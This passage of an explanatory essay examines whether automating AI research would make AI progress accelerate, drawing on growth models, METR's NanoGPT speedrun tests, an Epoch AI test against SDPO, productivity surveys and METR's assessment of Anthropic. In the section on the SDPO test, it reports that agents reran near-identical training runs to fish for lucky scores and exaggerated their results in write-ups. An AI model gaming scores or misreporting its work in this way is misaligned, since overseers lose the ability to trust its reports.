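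If AI researchers also design better chips, the number of AI researchers grows with both software and chip quality. Suppose 1% more cumulative research labour eventually yields 0.53% better software, as in the worked example, and 0.6% better chips. Research labour then rises by about 1.13%, which is more than the 1% needed for the loop to keep accelerating. Neither software research nor chip research could sustain the loop alone.

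Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add up returns in this way. They give very rough odds that each loop would accelerate if nobody deliberately slowed it down:

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | 50% |
| Chip technology only | 65% |
| Chip production only | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
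| All three | 90% |

The argument for the high figure for chip production is that once robots can build chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, even without new ideas. Depletion matters less here because physical production doesn't depend on continual discoveries.

The main weakness of these arguments as answers to the fixed-compute question is that they assume compute can grow. Better chip designs add nothing to K or E until factories have produced the chips and labs have installed them, which takes far longer than copying a new algorithm to existing machines. The extra loops might therefore contribute very little during the months when a software explosion would have to happen. The arguments make a stronger case that progress would eventually speed up again after software research alone had slowed down.

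The six-year result also depends on how quickly automation spreads. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

### What if experiments are the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would raise algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold.

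In the worked example, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 is enough to produce this result. The thousandfold rise in labour then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.4, and further growth in labour adds almost nothing. Progress falls below its old pace after about seven months, when A has only doubled. On these assumptions, full automation of research would be hard to notice in the record of algorithmic progress.

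Interviews with AI researchers suggest a weaker bottleneck. According to Davidson and Houlden, researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow their progress by about 40%. With λ at 0.5 and equal weights, the equation predicts a slowdown of 44% if σ is 1 (Cobb-Douglas) and 57% if σ is 0.5, so the answers fit Cobb-Douglas better. But they are guesses about a tenfold cut, and someone who could manage with a tenth of today's compute might be unable to do anything useful with a thousandth.

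A better reply to the sceptics is that AI researchers could reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose that doubling A halves the compute needed for a useful experiment. The lab then has twice as many researchers and can run twice as many experiments, so R doubles whatever the value of σ, and growth again accelerates if r is above 1. With σ at 0.5 and r at 1.06, the thousandfold rise in labour still gives only a 1.4-fold speed-up at first, but the speed-up no longer fades, and A keeps growing about 4.7-fold a year on fixed compute.

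This works only if useful experiments don't have to grow more demanding as the lab's best model improves. A lab could ensure this by no longer improving its best model, but then its AI researchers would become more numerous but not more capable. If the lab kept improving the model, its AI researchers would get better and might choose experiments more wisely, but the lab could run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

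## Do AI researchers run into diminishing returns in practice?

AI agents can now work on a research problem for days without help. Researchers can therefore give an agent increasingly large budgets and measure how its progress changes, instead of inferring the effect of extra machine labour from the history of human research.

### Agents and people on the same problem

In July 2026, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Competitors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, through 82 records.

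METR first estimated how much human labor progress took. Two of the most prolific competitors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, which works out to about 14 hours for each 1%. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind the other records, and scaled up its estimates because those for the six known records were too low. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

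METR then had six AI models try to beat a training-speed record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each over five days. Most of the money went on chip time for experiments. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, vanished when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate of progress, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

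METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. It was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. People are better value than agents above that budget because the better agents gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, so each further improvement cost more than the last. The cost of a 1% gain by people, by contrast, had hardly changed since early 2025.

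The horizons depend heavily on how much it would cost people to achieve a given gain, which is partly guesswork. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The agents' setup was also wasteful, because they had 32 chips available at all times and ran many unnecessary experiments. METR thinks a better setup would make the same gains cheaper but wouldn't make them much larger.

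### Ideas beyond an agent's reach

A plateau like this can have two causes. The pool of ideas may be nearly empty, or the searcher may be unable to find what is left. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, separate the two by comparing an agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can never get the high ones. A person can reach every apple, but picks more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

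h · e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−b·y)

where h is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are spending on agents and people, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. (Cunningham and Shetty use λ and r for some of these, but both letters already have other meanings here.)

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the ideas and find those ten times as fast as people do (a = 1, b = 0.1). The table gives the share of all ideas found.

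| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

Agents are ahead until the budget reaches about 3.4, when people overtake them. Doubling the agents' budget from 2 to 4 adds less than 4 percentage points, while the same increase for people adds 15. Even with an unlimited budget, agents would find no more than people would with a budget of 3.6. The best plan is to spend the first 1.35 units on agents and the rest on people.

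In this model, a new agent gives progress a one-time boost. Once it has found the improvements it can, people keep finding the same percentage of the remaining ones per dollar as before. A more capable agent then gives another boost. If developers release new agents often enough, overall progress can look smooth even though each agent soon plateaus.

The NanoGPT results are better explained by the agents' limited ability to find good ideas than by a lack of ideas left to find. By July, the competition's record beat both agents' final times, so better ideas existed. The agents also mostly tried similar ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few settings. Cunningham and Shetty describe a similar pattern in an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 helped, together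 cutting the training time by about 11%, but Karpathy didn't consider them novel research.

The Jones equation can't represent this difference, because it describes the state of knowledge with a single number, A. Two programs can be equally efficient even though one has plenty of easy improvements left and the other has none. Cunningham and Shetty link the two models by setting

A = [ln(1/share left)]^(1/β)

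With people alone, this gives A = (b·y)^(1/β), so each doubling of cumulative effort yields 1/β doublings of A, as in the Jones equation with λ = 1. With agents alone, A stops rising once they have found every idea within their reach. An analyst who watched only the agents would conclude that the returns to research, r, had fallen to zero, even though r hadn't changed for people.

Possible improvements can also run out in one part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute use adds up. If each takes half of a lab's compute and agents make one of them need almost no compute, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising until someone improves the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement to begin with. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

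The apple-picking model leaves out experiment compute and covers only agents working alone, not people working with AI. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new ideas that agents can easily find, though they probably do. Whether agents could sustain their own improvement depends on how many ideas are just beyond what they can find now. Cunningham and Shetty suspect there are few in pretraining and more in prompting and the software around a model, where agents can test many variations with little compute.

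### Questions that people have already answered

Setting agents a problem that people have recently solved can rule out the possibility that there are no ideas left to find. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

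Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

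Coming up with the idea for SDPO wasn't the only difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions with no automatic score. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

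The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to the ones the human authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

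Both agents also finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. A larger budget would therefore not have helped, and the obstacle was not a shortage of ideas or compute.

These tests compare the agents with work that was more successful than most human projects, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked and Kirgis and colleagues chose good papers. An agent that fails to match that work might still be as productive as an average researcher. The samples are also tiny, and the graders in the second test knew that an AI had written the papers they graded and may have preferred their own approach.

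Newer tests show a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none useful. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine learning research problems. Five models with H100 chips and 12 hours all fell short of its target.

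Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The best models have also improved since the summer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, ahead of the models in the two main tests.

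### What can short, scored tasks show about φ?

An agent's plateau is weak evidence about φ, because if people can still find improvements after the agent stops finding them, the agent's own limitations caused the plateau.

Human results on the NanoGPT speedrun are more informative. The cost to people of each 1% gain stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If λ is 1, this implies that β is close to 0 and φ is close to 1, so ideas barely became harder to find, even in percentage terms. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

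That doubt is reasonable, because the estimates of hours are too rough to reveal a small rise in cost. Over a single doubling of speed, a β of 0.5 would make the average cost only about 19% higher in the second half of the period than in the first. The result also depends on where the period starts. Before early 2025, a 1% gain cost only about $200, because competitors were mostly importing known techniques. Including those records would give a β well above 0. Even the later records sometimes drew on outside research, whose cost METR didn't count.

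A short task with a clear score also lacks much of what makes frontier research difficult. The two competitors METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. That may be true when a full test takes two minutes, but we can't infer that it holds for research where a test takes weeks. Because the model's size is fixed, the speedrun also can't show which gains would grow or shrink with scale.

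Ideas also differ in how much they help later researchers. A competitor invented Muon, an optimiser, for the speedrun. It cut training time by 21%, and the developers of several large models have since adopted it. The competition's maintainer thought the agents' changes were mostly adjustments to settings and less useful for other models. If agents mainly produce gains of this kind, A would rise without giving future researchers much to build on, and a φ estimated from human research would be too high for agents.

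These tasks are a good measure of how agents are improving. On NanoGPT, GPT-5 found no improvement, while Opus 4.8, released less than a year later, found a gain equivalent to about three days of human work. If newer models keep getting further at that pace, the plateau of any one model may not matter much.

### How much does AI raise research effort?

Most researchers use AI as an assistant, and tests of autonomous agents don't measure how much this helps. The evidence comes largely from surveys of researchers. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold rise in productivity in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks). Technical workers in a METR survey reported a 1.4- to 2-fold rise.

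Measures based on lines of code give higher figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines that each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But if coding takes half of a researcher's time, doing it eight times as fast raises total output only 1.8-fold.

Self-reports are unreliable, too. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity.

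Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% rise in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from the condition

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of ln A) > 1

They estimate that r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They get the third number, about 6.5, from the slope of index scores against the logarithm of training compute. The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5 (about 0.15).

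To see why, suppose A rises 2.7-fold (one unit of ln A), which raises the index by 6.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, effort also rises 2.7-fold, just enough to produce another 2.7-fold rise in A. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Their 9% estimate of the actual rise uses the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

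The second number, the fourfold figure, is the least reliable of the three. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. The value of r is also uncertain and can change the answer. The table shows the product of the three numbers, which must be above 1.

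| Assumptions | Rise in effort per point | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, r = 1 | 9% | 0.6 |
| Twofold uplift, r = 1 | 4% | 0.3 |
| Fourfold uplift for labour only, with a weight of 30% | 3% | 0.2 |
| Fourfold uplift, r = 0.6 (A grows 1.9-fold a year) | 9% | 0.3 |
| Fourfold uplift, r = 2.1 (A grows tenfold a year) | 9% | 1.2 |

Only the last row meets the condition, and it combines a generous estimate of uplift with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the condition did not hold on average over those 16 points.

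But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the return would have been 6% per point at first and 19% by the end, well above the threshold. As evidence of such a rise, Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also suggest a way to estimate the return without surveys. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that one index point is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the rise in total effort. If the figure is 30%, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. If it is 15%, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. No lab has published its share, but the part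 of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents has been growing very quickly.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

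The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress is more than the Jones equation predicts from the reported uplift. If Anthropic's efficiency had been tripling and its training compute quadrupling every year, doubling that pace without faster growth in compute would require efficiency to grow 36-fold a year, which is 3.3 times as fast as before on a log scale. But with λ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, a fourfold rise in labour speeds up the flow of ideas only 1.4 times. Either research labour has a much stronger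 effect than these values imply, or something else contributed, such as a productive new area of research. The lower estimate, in which overall progress sped up 1.4 times, is much easier to explain because efficiency would need to grow only 1.9 times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns. This is compatible with the plateaus on NanoGPT, because Anthropic kept replacing its models during those months with better ones that could find improvements the previous ones had missed.

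Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the apple-picking model, the acceleration compounds only if each generation of agents finds enough new ideas to extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase. A year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether this is happening, because a series of one-time boosts would look much the same.
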